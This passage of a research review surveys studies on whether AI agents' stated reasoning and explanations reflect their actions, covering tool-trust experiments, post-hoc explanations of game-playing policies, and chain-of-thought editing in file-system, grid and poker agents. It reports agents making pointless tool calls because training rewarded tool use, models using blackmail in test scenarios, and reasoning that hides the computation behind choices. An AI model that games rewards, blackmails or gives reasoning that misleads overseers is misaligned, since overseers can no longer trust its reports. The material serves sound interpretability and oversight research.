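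Findings about tool outputs may not apply to user messages. Yang and colleagues also tested six of the models with the same false information in the user's message instead of a tool's output. The agents adopted false search results at similar rates from the user (77.4%) and the tool (75.4%), but they adopted false calculations much less often from the user (1.8%) than from the tool (40.2%). The two conditions also differed in the tools available to the agent, which may explain part of the difference.

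The agents' written reasoning did not reliably show which answer they would give. In runs where two Qwen models adopted a wrong calculation, their final reasoning still mentioned a conflict 88–96% of the time and the correct value 64–73%.

Agents also make the opposite mistake. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) describes models that relied on their own mathematical reasoning even though a tool had returned the correct result. These cases made up at least 15% of errors in every combination of four models and four problem sets.

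Some agents answer questions about a picture by requesting enlarged sections, or crops, of it. *VisualNeedle* (2026) reports a test that let agents choose their crops but returned blurred ones. Accuracy dropped substantially, so the agents relied on the detail they had asked to see. Two leading models still did better with crops from random places than with no crops, perhaps because some happened to contain the target.

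By contrast, *CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found many correct answers that could not have come from the requested crops. The study checked two smaller agents on questions about small objects in large pictures. At least one crop contained the object for only 57% of one agent's correct answers and 43% of the other's. In the other cases, the agent may have seen enough in the full picture or guessed from the answer options. Hou and colleagues suspect that the agents learned to make pointless requests because training rewarded them for using a tool, whatever they did with the result. The gridworld agent's bonus for valid questions gave it a similar incentive.

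A correct answer after a request is weak evidence that the request helped. *EgoUseBench* (2026) describes a check for this in agents that choose items on websites. Reviewers went through 78 successful runs and recorded whether a user's reply had settled which item to choose, or whether the agent could already have worked it out from what it had seen.

### Querying a source after judging it useless

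An agent can also recognise that the replies are worthless and keep asking. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, using questions that require two facts. Each question came with ten paragraphs, two of which held the facts, and the agent had eight actions to search them and answer. When the source failed, the agent received a paragraph from a different question. In some runs the source never recovered, and in others it recovered after one to three bad results, so giving up immediately was not always right.

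After each result, Zhang and colleagues asked a copy of the agent whether the result was useful or useless. They used a copy so that the question would not influence the agent itself. They tested four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Search-R1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to search. The models called a failing source's results useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after judging five results in a row useless, five of the seven agents stopped searching to answer on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped to answer on 1 question out of 284, although it was right on 114 of the 284 when the researchers made it answer at that point.

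Persistence could be reasonable if the agents expected the source to recover. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked the agents to estimate their chances of success if they answered now and if they continued. One model's estimates favoured answering at 595 points, but it answered at only 32 of them. The original prompt didn't mention the limit on actions. When the researchers stated it, the three smallest models tended to wait until the last action to answer. When the researchers doubled the limit, those models waited until the sixteenth action and were no more successful on a source that never recovered.

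To find out whether the verdicts had any influence on stopping, Zhang and colleagues compared agents at the same step:

Δ = P(answer | every result so far judged useless) − P(answer | latest judged useless, an earlier one judged useful)

Δ is positive if a longer run of useless results makes an agent more likely to stop, and zero if the agent stops after a fixed number of steps. For the four open models, Δ was between −0.11 and −0.02. A negative value can partly reflect good behavior, because the agents may have answered once they found something useful. But in a separate analysis, further useless results did not make the three smallest models more likely to stop. Claude Sonnet 5 did somewhat better on a related measure (+0.12), but it still used up all its actions on 45% of the questions where five useless verdicts in a row would have justified stopping.

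The verdicts from the copies mostly matched what the open models wrote in their reasoning. After writing five times in a row that a result was useless, the smaller models answered on at most 0.4% of questions and the largest on 6%. These remarks described the results accurately but poorly predicted when the agent would stop. They may have reflected something that guided other choices, because when Zhang and colleagues added a backup search tool, two of the models switched to it after the first useless result. However, the prompt had suggested switching, and two other models often stayed with the failing tool.

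Zhang and colleagues then had the software, rather than the agents, decide when to stop. After five consecutive useless verdicts, an agent could only answer. Averaged across failure patterns, Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate rose from 50.1% to 59.8%, and the four open models gained between 2.6 and 6.5 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 2.2 points, which could be chance. Stating the same rule in the prompt worked less well, and only two of the open models followed it even partly.

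The rule worked less well when the software used random verdicts that were "useless" equally often, so some of the gain came from the timing of the agents' verdicts. But the rule worked about as well with verdicts from a simple program that compared the words in each result with those in the question. The agents were therefore failing to act on information that even a crude check could supply.

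## Explanations written for a policy after it has acted

Many policies output only actions, so a second system has to write any explanation. That system may receive only the agent's action and situation, or it may also receive numbers from inside the policy's network. These inputs limit what it can accurately report.

### Reasons borrowed from human players

Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, trained a translation network to explain the moves of an agent that plays Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and a river with floating logs. They asked 12 people to play while thinking aloud, and collected 225 pairs of a move and a spoken reason. From these they built a grammar that produces a suitable sentence for any situation and move, and they trained the network on the grammar's sentences. The network takes the move and the board before and after it,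 and writes a reason in the first person.

The explanation model receives only the board and the move, so two agents that made the same move on the same board would get the same explanation, even if one was avoiding a truck and the other was moving at random. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge this by defining a rationalisation as what a person in full control of the agent would most likely say, which need not reflect how the agent decided. They also note that reinforcement learning agents don't learn to play Frogger as people do, so a person's reason for a move may be a poor guide to the agent's.

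According to the grammar, 69–80% of the network's sentences fitted the situation on three maps. Always using the most common kind of sentence would have scored 17–20%.

Fifty-three people then watched three robots make identical moves. One gave rationalisations, one announced each move ("I will move right"), and one displayed utility values, numerical estimates of how good a move is. Viewers ranked the rationalising robot first most often and the numerical robot last most often, although the numbers were the closest of the three to what a reinforcement learning agent computes. The numbers were of little help to viewers because they don't show what makes a move good. Still, the ranking shows that people can be most satisfied with the explanation that contains the least information about the policy.

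The same problem appears in another form in a follow-up, *Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019), which used over 2,000 explained moves from 60 players to train two versions of the network. One received a 7-by-7 window of squares around the frog, and the other received the whole board. For the same move to the right, the first version's explanation was that there were cars to the left and in front, while the second's was that a more central position left more time to react.

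When 65 people compared the versions, 48 said the whole-board explanations gave them more confidence in the agent, and 15 chose the others. They associated the whole-board explanations with planning ahead. But the researchers had found that a simple reinforcement learning agent plays Frogger well with only a limited window. Whole-board explanations of such an agent's moves could cite cars and logs that the agent never received as input, and readers would probably like them better for it. In the study itself, humans made the moves, so there was no agent's policy for the explanations to match.

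### Explanations read off the agent's attention

HEX-RL, an agent for text adventure games such as Zork, draws on more of the policy for its explanations. It stores what it learns about the game as a graph of simple facts, such as "egg is interactable" (Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu, 2021, *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language*). The graph's four parts cover the attributes of objects, the player's possessions, the objects in the room, and other information such as location. The agent's network gives each fact an attention weight, which sets how much that fact contributes to the summary of the game that the network uses to pick an action. The explanation consists of the facts with the largest weights, put into fixed sentence templates. For example, when the agent takes the egg, the explanation is that the egg is interactable.

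Because the weights are part of the computation, this explanation could change if the network started to rely on different facts, even if its moves stayed the same. But a large weight doesn't show that a fact decided the action. Let q be a summary of the game's text and the whole graph, gᵢ the i-th part of the graph, and αᵢ the weights on that part. The network combines them as

v = q + Σ αᵢ · gᵢ

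and chooses its action from v. The same facts are already in q, so a highlighted fact could have no effect through the second term while its information reaches the policy through the first. A fact can also raise the chances of several actions equally. That the egg is interactable is as good a reason for opening it or throwing it as for taking it.

A researcher could test the explanation by removing the fact from the graph and the text and checking whether the agent still takes the egg. Peng and colleagues instead asked forty people to compare these explanations with phrases that a different set of attention weights picked out of the game's text. Most preferred the explanations from the graph on all three measures: confidence in the agent's choice, human-likeness and understandability.

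HEX-RL also produces explanations of whole games, which draw less on the policy. A program searches saved games for steps that depend on one another. The agent must take the egg before opening it, so "open egg" becomes the reason for "take egg". This dependency comes from the game, so an agent that picked up everything it found would produce the same pattern in the saved games. The program then keeps the steps that a language model trained on human play predicts, which again favours the reasons a person would have. Readers said these explanations helped them better understand how the agent's actions served its goal.

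### Predictors trained beside the policy

A reinforcement learning agent usually estimates future reward as a single number. If the number is low, it doesn't show whether the goal is far away or a staircase is close. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, recover this information by training an extra network, called an influence predictor, for each source of reward. In their gridworld, the predictor for source c learns from the agent's experience by the rule

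U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ · max U_c(s′, a′)

where r_c is the reward from that source after action a in state s, and s′ is the next state. The maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Taking the absolute value turns a penalty into a positive number, so the predictor for stairs gives high values near stairs.

A user can then ask why the agent didn't go down. The program simulates the agent's route and the user's alternative, averages each predictor's output along each route, and describes the difference in words. One explanation is that going down would take the agent past dangerous blue obstacles and that "going up feels safer".

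The predictors learn from the agent's training experience, but their values don't reflect the agent's own goals. Because of the maximum in the rule, the predictor for a penalty measures how soon an agent that wanted the penalty could reach it, while the real agent is trying to avoid it. If moves never go wrong, a careful agent can walk past a blue obstacle safely, but the predictor still gives a high value there. Some of the danger is real during training, because this kind of agent then acts partly at random.

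The gridworld predictors also used a discount factor of 0.5, while the agent used 0.99. A reward ten steps away therefore keeps about 0.1% of its weight (0.5¹⁰) for the predictor and about 90% (0.99¹⁰) for the agent. The explanations will tend to name whatever is close to the route, even when a distant goal matters more to the agent.

Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested the new explanations on 81 people, who had to predict whether the agent would go up or down. Some coloured shapes carried a penalty, but the participants weren't told which. The software arranged the first round so that everyone guessed wrong, then showed each group a different kind of explanation, or none. In the next two rounds, 86% of those who read the new explanations predicted both moves correctly, compared with 67% of those who saw the agent's average value for each route, 63% of those who saw a map of its values, and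 55% of those who saw no explanation. Only the difference between the new explanations and no explanation was statistically significant.

The new explanations named the dangerous colour, which was the fact participants needed. A notice that blue squares carry a penalty might have helped them just as much, although it would contain nothing about the policy. The study needed a group given such a notice to show that the predictors added anything.

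The researchers also checked how often the predictors behind the explanations agreed with the agent's actions. When they subtracted the negative predictor's value from the positive one's and picked the action with the highest result, it matched the agent's action 72% of the time across all states. A classifier trained on the two predictors' values matched it 76% of the time. Agreement rose to 83% in states where at least one predictor exceeded a threshold.

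### What the 3.13% error measures

Alabdulkarim and colleagues report much closer agreement in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game in which their agent gathers materials and makes tools to reach a diamond. There they trained 15 predictors for things such as collecting wood, making a sword and losing health. They added up the positive predictors, subtracted the negative ones, and compared the total ŷ with the agent's own estimate y of its future reward in each state:

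error = √[ (1/N) Σ ((ŷ − y) / y)² ]

The error averaged 3.13% over nine runs, which used the same trained agent and map but different starting points. The researchers take this as a sign that the predictors are very similar to the policy.

Most of this agreement follows from arithmetic. An agent's total reward is the sum of its rewards from each source, so its expected future reward must be the sum of the expected rewards from each source. Milani and colleagues give this identity for methods that split up the reward:

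Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Here Q is the reward the agent can expect after action a in state s, and Q_c is the part that comes from source c. The identity holds for any policy, whatever its network responds to. In Crafter, the predictors learned from the agent's behaviour and used the same discount factor as the agent. If they forecast each kind of reward well, their total must be close to the agent's estimate. The 3.13% is therefore good evidence that the forecasts are accurate, but it would be just as low for an agent that avoided zombies because of the colour of the grass around them.

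It is also weak evidence about any single predictor. Reaching the diamond earned 50 points, and every other achievement was worth between −1 and 1. With Crafter's discount factor of 0.95, a diamond ten steps away is worth 50 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 30 points. A predictor that missed an immediate penalty of 1 point would change the total by only about 3%. The small rewards make up more of the total further from the diamond, so the predictors can't all have been poor. But if one was too high and another too low, the errors would cancel.

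The agent doesn't choose its actions from this estimate. Its network has one output for choosing actions and another that estimates future reward to guide training. A close match with the second output is only indirect evidence about the first.

Even if an agent did choose by value, its choice would depend on differences between options, which can be small. In one example from the gridworld study, the agent's average values for the two routes were 9.85 and 9.69, a gap of 1.6%. A 3% error could put two such routes in the wrong order.

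### Language models that explain behaviour

Large language models can write explanations without a collection of human ones, but they need some information about the policy. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) get this information by training a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the state, to choose the same actions as the agent. To explain an action, they extract the tests that the tree applied to reach its decision, turn them into text, and give them to a language model with a description of the task and some examples.

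The researchers tried this on a simulated rescue mission, with a medic who treats victims and an engineer who clears rubble. The agents followed hand-written rules, so the researchers knew the true reasons for their actions, which is rarely possible with a trained network. Under one set of rules the agents explored every room before clearing rubble or rescuing victims, while under another they cleared rubble and rescued victims as soon as they found them.

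Some moves fit both strategies. When the agents were exploring first, GPT-4 identified the strategy behind such moves in 90% of cases if it was given the tests from the tree. It identified the strategy in no cases when it was given examples of the agent's past moves instead, or when it was given neither. Each of these figures comes from 20 cases. Without the tree, GPT-4 assumed that the agents were rescuing, as a person told about a rescue mission might. Even with the tree, the explanations of these ambiguous moves named the right destination only 35% of the time.

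These results show that the tree can correct a language model's assumptions, but hand-written rules are easy for a tree to copy. A trained network may compute its actions quite differently from the tree that imitates it. The explanation uses the tree's tests, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these may not represent the agent's actual decision process.

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Translate Policy to Language*, train the explainer itself. One of their tests used a policy trained to play the strategy game StarCraft II. The explaining model receives four consecutive steps of a game, with the last action hidden, and writes an analysis of what the agent will do and why. Other language models then read the game history and the analysis and estimate the probability of each action. The explainer earns reward when its text makes the true action a more likely guess. The reward for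 the k-th sentence is

r_k = p(true action | first k sentences) − p(true action | first k − 1 sentences)

The readers' judgements are noisy, so Yang and colleagues train another model on the cases where the readers guessed correctly, and use its estimates as the probabilities.

GPT-4o could infer the true action, out of 12 possible actions, from the trained explainer's explanations 76.4% of the time. The rate was 58.2% with an explainer that had only imitated sample explanations, and 64.0% with one trained directly on the readers' judgements. Some explanations stated the action, but hiding those statements lowered the 76.4% rate only to 74.3%.

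To earn this reward, the explainer has to work out the action. Its text therefore describes one way a language model can infer the action, which may differ from how the policy chose it. In one example, the agent went north when no enemies were in view and every ally was at full health. The explanation was that north might offer a better vantage point or help to avoid threats. Before the additional training, the explainer had predicted east, for similarly general reasons. It had learned to predict the agent's direction, but the reasons it gave would suit any direction.

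The human test in this study provides even less evidence about policies, because it used mathematics problems. Readers reached the right answer 89% of the time with the new explanations and 64% with the next best. But the "decision" to be explained was the correct answer, so a good explanation was just a good solution. Yang and colleagues claim only behavioural faithfulness, meaning that their explanations reproduce the outputs that go with given inputs.

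### Ratings and predictions

People may not prefer the explanations that best help them predict an agent's actions. Zhang and colleagues asked 29 people to predict the rescue agent's next move. The odds of a correct prediction were 4 to 18 times higher when people saw explanations based on the decision tree than when they saw no explanation, explanations based on past moves, or the tree's tests written out in a template. (The paper's main text and appendix disagree about which ratio belongs to which comparison.) But when people chose the more helpful of two explanations, they showed no clear preference for the tree-based ones over those based on past moves. Some admitted that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but still liked it as much or more, because it could have been true of another agent. The participants also couldn't reliably tell which explanations contained invented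 facts.

Prediction is the better test, because the agent's next move shows whether the reader was right. It doesn't require anyone to know the agent's reasoning. But the same study includes a case in which it picks the wrong explanation. Under a third set of rules, the agents ignored rubble and victims and followed a fixed route. GPT-4 explained their moves and then predicted the next one from its own explanation:

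| Information given to GPT-4 | Strategy identified | Next action predicted | Reason for next action identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests from the decision tree | 80% | 40% | 25% |
| Examples of past moves | 5% | 65% | 0% |
| Neither | 0% | 35% | 0% |

When GPT-4 was given the agent's past moves, it could detect that the agent alternated between moving north and south, and it predicted the agent's moves well without ever giving the right reason for them. Someone who judged the explanations by prediction alone would choose the ones that almost always misidentified the strategy.

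A harder case for every method is a pair of policies that choose the same action in every situation tested but respond to different features of it. A faithful explainer should describe them differently:

| Method | What it receives from the policy | Would it describe the two policies differently? |
|---|---|---|
| Rationales learned from players | the action | no |
| HEX-RL's step-by-step explanations | attention weights | possibly |
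| Influence predictors | states, actions and rewards from training | only if the policies' training experience differed |
| Decision tree and language model | states and actions | no |
| Explainer trained on readers' guesses | states and actions | no |

### When prediction is enough

Zhang and colleagues defend explanations written after a policy has acted by arguing that an explanation need only be faithful enough to be useful. People have only rough ideas of what moves other people, pets and robots, yet can plan around them without knowing how they work. This defence is reasonable when someone works beside an agent in familiar conditions and only needs to anticipate what it will do. It is weaker when conditions change, because an explanation that names the wrong cause can predict well while that cause and the true one occur together.

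Suppose a delivery robot learns its routes in a building where a yellow stripe on the floor marks every staircase. The robot loses reward when it falls. Its network learns to turn away from the stripes and does not respond to the stairs. The explanation given for each detour is that the stairs are dangerous. In this building, 30 corridors have stairs and a stripe, and 70 have neither. Someone who believes the explanation will predict the robot's route correctly in all 100 corridors.

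The owners then move the robot to a building where 30 corridors have both a stripe and stairs, 50 have neither, 15 have only a stripe, and 5 have only stairs. The explanation still predicts the robot's route in 80 of the 100 corridors. It fails in the 15 with only a stripe, where the robot makes a pointless detour, and in the 5 with only stairs, where the robot drives towards them.

The methods above could all miss this. A decision tree can't test for stripes if its designers never listed stripes among the features of the state. If they listed both stripes and stairs, a test for either would fit the first building equally well. An influence predictor trained on the robot's camera images might also learn to respond to stripes. Its values would then match the robot's in both buildings, but its label would still be "stairs", because designers name each predictor after a source of reward. The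 program's explanations would therefore cite stairs in corridors that have none.

People also use explanations to decide what to change. Alabdulkarim and colleagues suggest that a user who learns that an agent is avoiding the stairs could block them off. Blocking them would help only if the stairs were the true cause. This robot would keep making its detour, even with the stairs blocked, until somebody removed the stripe. Its developers could find the true cause in a simulator by deleting only the stripe and checking whether the robot still turns away from the stairs.

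## Editing the written reasoning of text agents

When an agent writes its reasoning before it acts, researchers can change the reasoning and check whether the action changes too.

### The main edits

Most edits used today go back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The model in that study had 175 billion parameters and wrote a few sentences of reasoning before answering multiple-choice questions.

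| Edit | What the researcher does | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | cuts the reasoning short and asks for an answer at once | whether the missing part mattered |
| Filler | replaces the reasoning with rows of dots | whether extra computing time is enough without the words |
| Inserted mistake | makes one step wrong and lets the model continue | whether later steps build on that one |
| Paraphrase | rewords the reasoning but keeps its meaning | whether the wording carries hidden information |
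| Transplant | inserts reasoning written for another situation | whether the action follows the text or the situation |

Lanham and colleagues used all of these except the transplant. In one of their questions, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. When they changed the 24% in the reasoning to 20%, the model clearly used the altered step, calculating 6%, which was not among the options, and then choosing 4.67%.

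The model's dependence on its reasoning varied greatly between tasks. Reasoning changed its answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. Filler did not improve accuracy, and paraphrasing hardly changed it, so where reasoning helped, its content seems to have been responsible. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the reasoning was unfaithful, because the text may still be an accurate report.

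The filler result may not hold for newer models. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* tested Claude Opus 4.5 on competition mathematics questions without written reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when it was given filler, such as a row of numbers, before answering. Some models can therefore do useful computation while processing text that reveals nothing about that computation.

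Researchers have since tried more kinds of edits, and some edit the written plans of driving and robot models. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) uses seven kinds, including inserting a step written by another model and inserting the opening of an argument on an unrelated topic. With all such edits, the model might never have written the new text itself, so Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, recommend resampling instead. The researcher lets the model continue many times from the same point and compares the continuations that have the desired property with those that don't. In decision-making tasks, hand-made edits had small and unstable effects compared with resampling, so an edit that changes nothing is weak evidence that the reasoning doesn't matter. In scenarios where models used blackmail, resampling showed that sentences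 about self-preservation had little effect on the decision, even though a reader might take them for the motive.

### A file system with changing locks

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, built a task in which an agent must infer facts it isn't told. The agent controls a small file system with three log files and a report, each locked or unlocked. It must move every unlocked log file to an archive, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked. It issues one command per turn for up to eight turns. At the start it sees which files are locked. After its second, fourth and sixth commands, a background program switches the lock on a random file and announces which file, but not whether it is now locked. The agent can use a turn to check, or infer the file's state from the history, which stays in its prompt.

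The main measure is the share of move and delete attempts that targeted a locked file. For the open model Qwen3-8B, this share was 22.8% without reasoning and 1.4–2.3% with it, depending on how much earlier text stayed in the prompt. For a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, it fell from 15.2% to 3.4–4.8%. Qwen3-8B also completed more episodes with reasoning (74–76%) than without it (44%), so the drop did not come from avoiding the task.

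Most of the benefit came from reasoning written just before the command. Deleting each turn's reasoning before the next turn made almost no difference to Qwen3-8B in these short episodes. Old notes could do harm. When a note correctly described a file as unlocked and the background program then locked the file, the agent without fresh reasoning moved it in 31 of 75 cases with the note and 10 without it. With both the note and fresh reasoning, it moved the file in 21 cases. In all 21, the agent had wrongly concluded in its reasoning that the file was unlocked, so its action agreed with its reasoning.

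To find out what it was about the reasoning that helped, Mouseli and Moayedi returned each model to 400 saved moments and varied the text before the command. The table gives the number of attempts on locked files out of all attempts:

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 43 (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
| Filler dots | 27 of 58 (47%) | 21 of 53 (40%) |
| Reasoning from another episode | 23 of 28 (82%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
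| Accurate list of locks and locations | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

These rates are not comparable with those for whole episodes, because the saved moments came from the third turn onwards and the model always took its most probable command.

Filler didn't help, so the benefit depended on the reasoning's content. More surprisingly, the accurate list helped much less than the model's own reasoning. Agents given the list checked less and moved more files, including files that the list showed as locked. The reasoning therefore did more than track the locks, and it seems to have also connected each file's state to the commands the rules allowed. When Qwen3-8B ran the full episodes without reasoning, 106 of its 112 violations on log files involved a file whose last stated value was "locked" and had not changed since.

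### Reasoning from the other history

Mouseli and Moayedi then made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one log file was locked at the start. They let the model reason about each version, then swapped the reasoning between them. Across 114 pairs, when Qwen3-8B had the reasoning it wrote for the same version, it moved the file 45 times when the file was unlocked and never when it was locked. When the file was locked but the reasoning came from the unlocked version, the model moved the file 43 times. In at most two pairs, changing the history but not the reasoning affected whether the model moved the file. Qwen3.5-9B behaved the same way.

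The swap also worked on Qwen3-8B when the file's lock had changed once since the start, so that the model had to combine two facts. With its own reasoning, the model moved the file in 4 of 122 pairs when the file was locked and in 37 when it was unlocked. With exchanged reasoning, it moved the file in 39 pairs when locked and 4 when unlocked. Exchanging the reasoning changed little for Qwen3.5-9B in this test. That model's own reasoning cut its moves of locked files from 98 to 7 in 303 pairs, but did not make it move unlocked files more often.

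Mouseli and Moayedi also tried a smaller edit, changing only the statements about the lock, from "locked" to "unlocked" or the reverse. This changed whether the agent moved the file in only one pair. The edit left the conclusions and plans in the rest of the text intact. In one edited trace, Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning described a file as unlocked but still included "don't touch", and the agent left the file alone. From this edit alone, a researcher might have drawn the opposite conclusion, that the reasoning did not affect what the agent did.

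### A choice that settles before the text announces it

Exchanging the reasoning shows that the text can determine the action, but not when the choice forms. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this timing in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, using gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The agent had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal in a 9-by-9 grid drawn in text. It saw the whole grid at every step. Before each move, it wrote a median of 1,480 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one).

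The researchers interrupted the reasoning at up to 80 points per decision, made the model choose a direction immediately, and recorded the probability of each of the four moves. They counted the choice as settled once the preferred move stopped changing for good. The move the agent eventually made had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. The preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, and the median settling point was 49% of the way through the reasoning.

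In 753 of the 1,276 decisions, the researchers could also identify a sentence that announced the move. The model's preference settled before that sentence in all but one of these cases, by a median of 523 tokens. So for several hundred words, the text could read as if the model were undecided, even though it would already have given its final answer.

The method may exaggerate this lead. An announcement counted only if no later sentence mentioned a different move, so if the text stated a decision, discussed an alternative and then restated the decision, only the restatement counted. A language model classified the sentences, and any early announcement it missed would also have lengthened the lead. Whether a preference had "settled" can be judged only in hindsight, because even when a move had a probability above 0.9, the preference changed again later in 8.9% of cases.

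Okcu and colleagues also combined the prompt from one decision with the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the reasoning from another, in which the agent had made a different move, and asked for a move immediately. Across 396 pairs, the move from the decision that supplied the reasoning had an average probability of 0.598–0.673, depending on how much of the reasoning was included. The move from the decision that supplied the prompt, and so the grid the agent saw, had an average probability of 0.129–0.165. Adding an instruction to disregard the reasoning changed the move in only 5.8% of cases.

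The effect at the earliest cut is surprisingly large. In ordinary runs, the eventual move had a probability of only about 0.35 after the first tenth of the reasoning, yet transplanting that much reasoning into a different grid gave the original run's move a probability of about 0.6. The pairs may have come from decisions that were unusually clear from the start. The model also couldn't continue reasoning, which might have allowed it to detect that the text described the wrong situation.

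The researchers appended one sentence claiming that the agent's second-choice move was correct, and this often changed the preferred move. Among cases where the second choice was not the move the agent finally made, the preference always switched to the second choice if the final move had a probability below 0.7, and switched in 62.5% of cases even if that probability was 0.95 or more. A similar sentence that named no move changed the preference in 9.6% of cases.

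Okcu and colleagues took three decisions where the agent walked into a wall, showed the model the same grid, and asked whether the direction it had chosen was blocked. It correctly answered yes each time. But these were only three cases from a small set of failures, and the model answered in a separate run, so it may not have worked out where the wall was when it chose. There is similar evidence from a larger sample of 161 instances in which the preferred move changed from one of the best available to a worse one. In 66 of them, the model's answers about the four neighbouring squares, the key and the door were all correct both before and after the change. Like the file agent that moved files listed as locked, this agent could have correct information available and still act against it.

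### Other evidence of early commitment

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found early commitment in other models, whose answers often settled in a single step, well before the reasoning ended. Stopping the reasoning at that step shortened it by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, examined decisions about whether to use a tool. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a network's internal activity, that could sometimes predict the decision before the model had written any reasoning. When they pushed the activity in the direction the probe had identified, between 7% and 79% of decisions reversed, depending on the model and the test. The reasoning that followed often justified the new decision. This is better evidence that the decision preceded the reasoning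 than the probe's predictions alone, because changing the internal state changed the behaviour.

Some decisions form late in the reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) probed a model for its decision to act or abstain. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored 0.64–0.68 over the first three quarters of the reasoning, about the same as a classifier that saw only the text. The score rose sharply to 0.976 at the very end.

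An answer that a probe can read from a model may also not be the model's decision. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) found that a probe placed just before the text mentions a possible answer may be detecting the upcoming mention instead of the final choice. This happened on two sets of reasoning problems, while on exam questions the final answer was the stronger signal. Okcu and colleagues partly guarded against this by separately examining the reasoning before the first mention of a candidate move, where confidence rose in nearly the same way. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), probes could read intermediate results of a calculation at many points, but the model's answer when asked directly usually became stably correct only near the end.

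### Poker decisions and the parser that misread them

In the file system and grid experiments, researchers chose the text and observed the agent's action. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, instead compared the ordinary reasoning of poker-playing agents with their actions. Wang checked separately whether an agent carries out the decision it states and whether that decision follows from its reasoning.

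At the first step, agents' actions rarely differed from the decisions they wrote on a separate line with a fixed label. The mismatch rate was 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. When Haiku and Flash-Lite didn't use the label, a program searched their reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" and compared the last one it found with the action. This gave much higher mismatch rates, 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Flash-Lite, in the cases the program could read. But agents mention several options in passing when they reason about poker, so the last phrase may not be the decision.

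The margins of error suggest that Haiku's two figures come from different sets of decisions, roughly 200 and 1,900, so a change of prompt may explain some of the drop. Flash-Lite's figures fit a single set of about 440 decisions, and its drop was nearly as large, so the parser probably caused most of the apparent disagreement in both models. Near-perfect agreement with a label is not very informative either, because the agent writes the label immediately before the action and only has to repeat itself.

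To examine the other step, Wang made the agents show their working. They had to estimate their equity, roughly the share of the pot that their hand could expect to win, and the pot odds:

pot odds = cost of calling / (pot + cost of calling)

They then had to write down a rule and a decision. The rule was to fold if the equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. In one hand, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167 and wrote the rule correctly, but it called when the rule required a raise. Haiku explained that its hand had only "marginal strength".

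Haiku's action differed from Wang's reference action in 731 of 1,928 decisions. Of the 653 errors that had all the labelled lines, 37.8% came from a poor estimate of equity, 33.4% came from misapplying the rule, and 28.8% were close calls. Haiku erred towards caution in 99.5% of the 218 cases where it misapplied the rule, calling, checking or folding when the rule required a raise. Only 8.4% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's errors came from misapplying the rule, and more than half came from poor estimates.

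The 99.5% may partly reflect the rule itself, which made errors in the other direction less likely. When the rule requires a raise, any mistake is a cautious one, and if nobody has bet, the pot odds are zero and the rule requires a raise with almost any hand. There is stronger evidence that the agent was hedging: telling it to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats reduced misapplications from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions, although 96.4% of the remaining ones were still cautious.

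It is less clear that the reasoning was unfaithful. The prompt supplied the rule and told the agent to copy it, so the agent may have done so without ever relying on the rule. The remark about marginal strength may have been the real reason for the call. If so, a reader would have understood the decision from the whole text but been misled by the numbers and the rule alone.

Parsing errors can also affect the other studies. The 523-token lead in the grid depends on finding the right sentence, and the 26.4% depended on finding the right phrase. Zaman and Srivastava's automatic checker missed most of the hints that human readers found in reasoning traces. Researchers should read a sample of the apparent contradictions before concluding that an agent contradicted itself.

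### How text can control a choice that formed earlier

The grid results seem at first to conflict. Replacing or adding text readily changes the choice, but if the choice settles halfway through the reasoning, the text after that point would seem to have no effect on it.

But a choice can form before the agent states it and still depend on earlier text, because a language model computes each new token from everything before it, including its own reasoning. In the first half of its reasoning, the grid agent mostly described the layout and located itself, and this description may have determined the move long before the agent named it. In 63% of decisions, the agent had already mentioned some move as a candidate by the time its preference settled. Before any reasoning, the eventual move had an average probability of only 0.34, compared with 0.25 for an even split between four moves, so the agent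 had made few of its choices firmly in advance.

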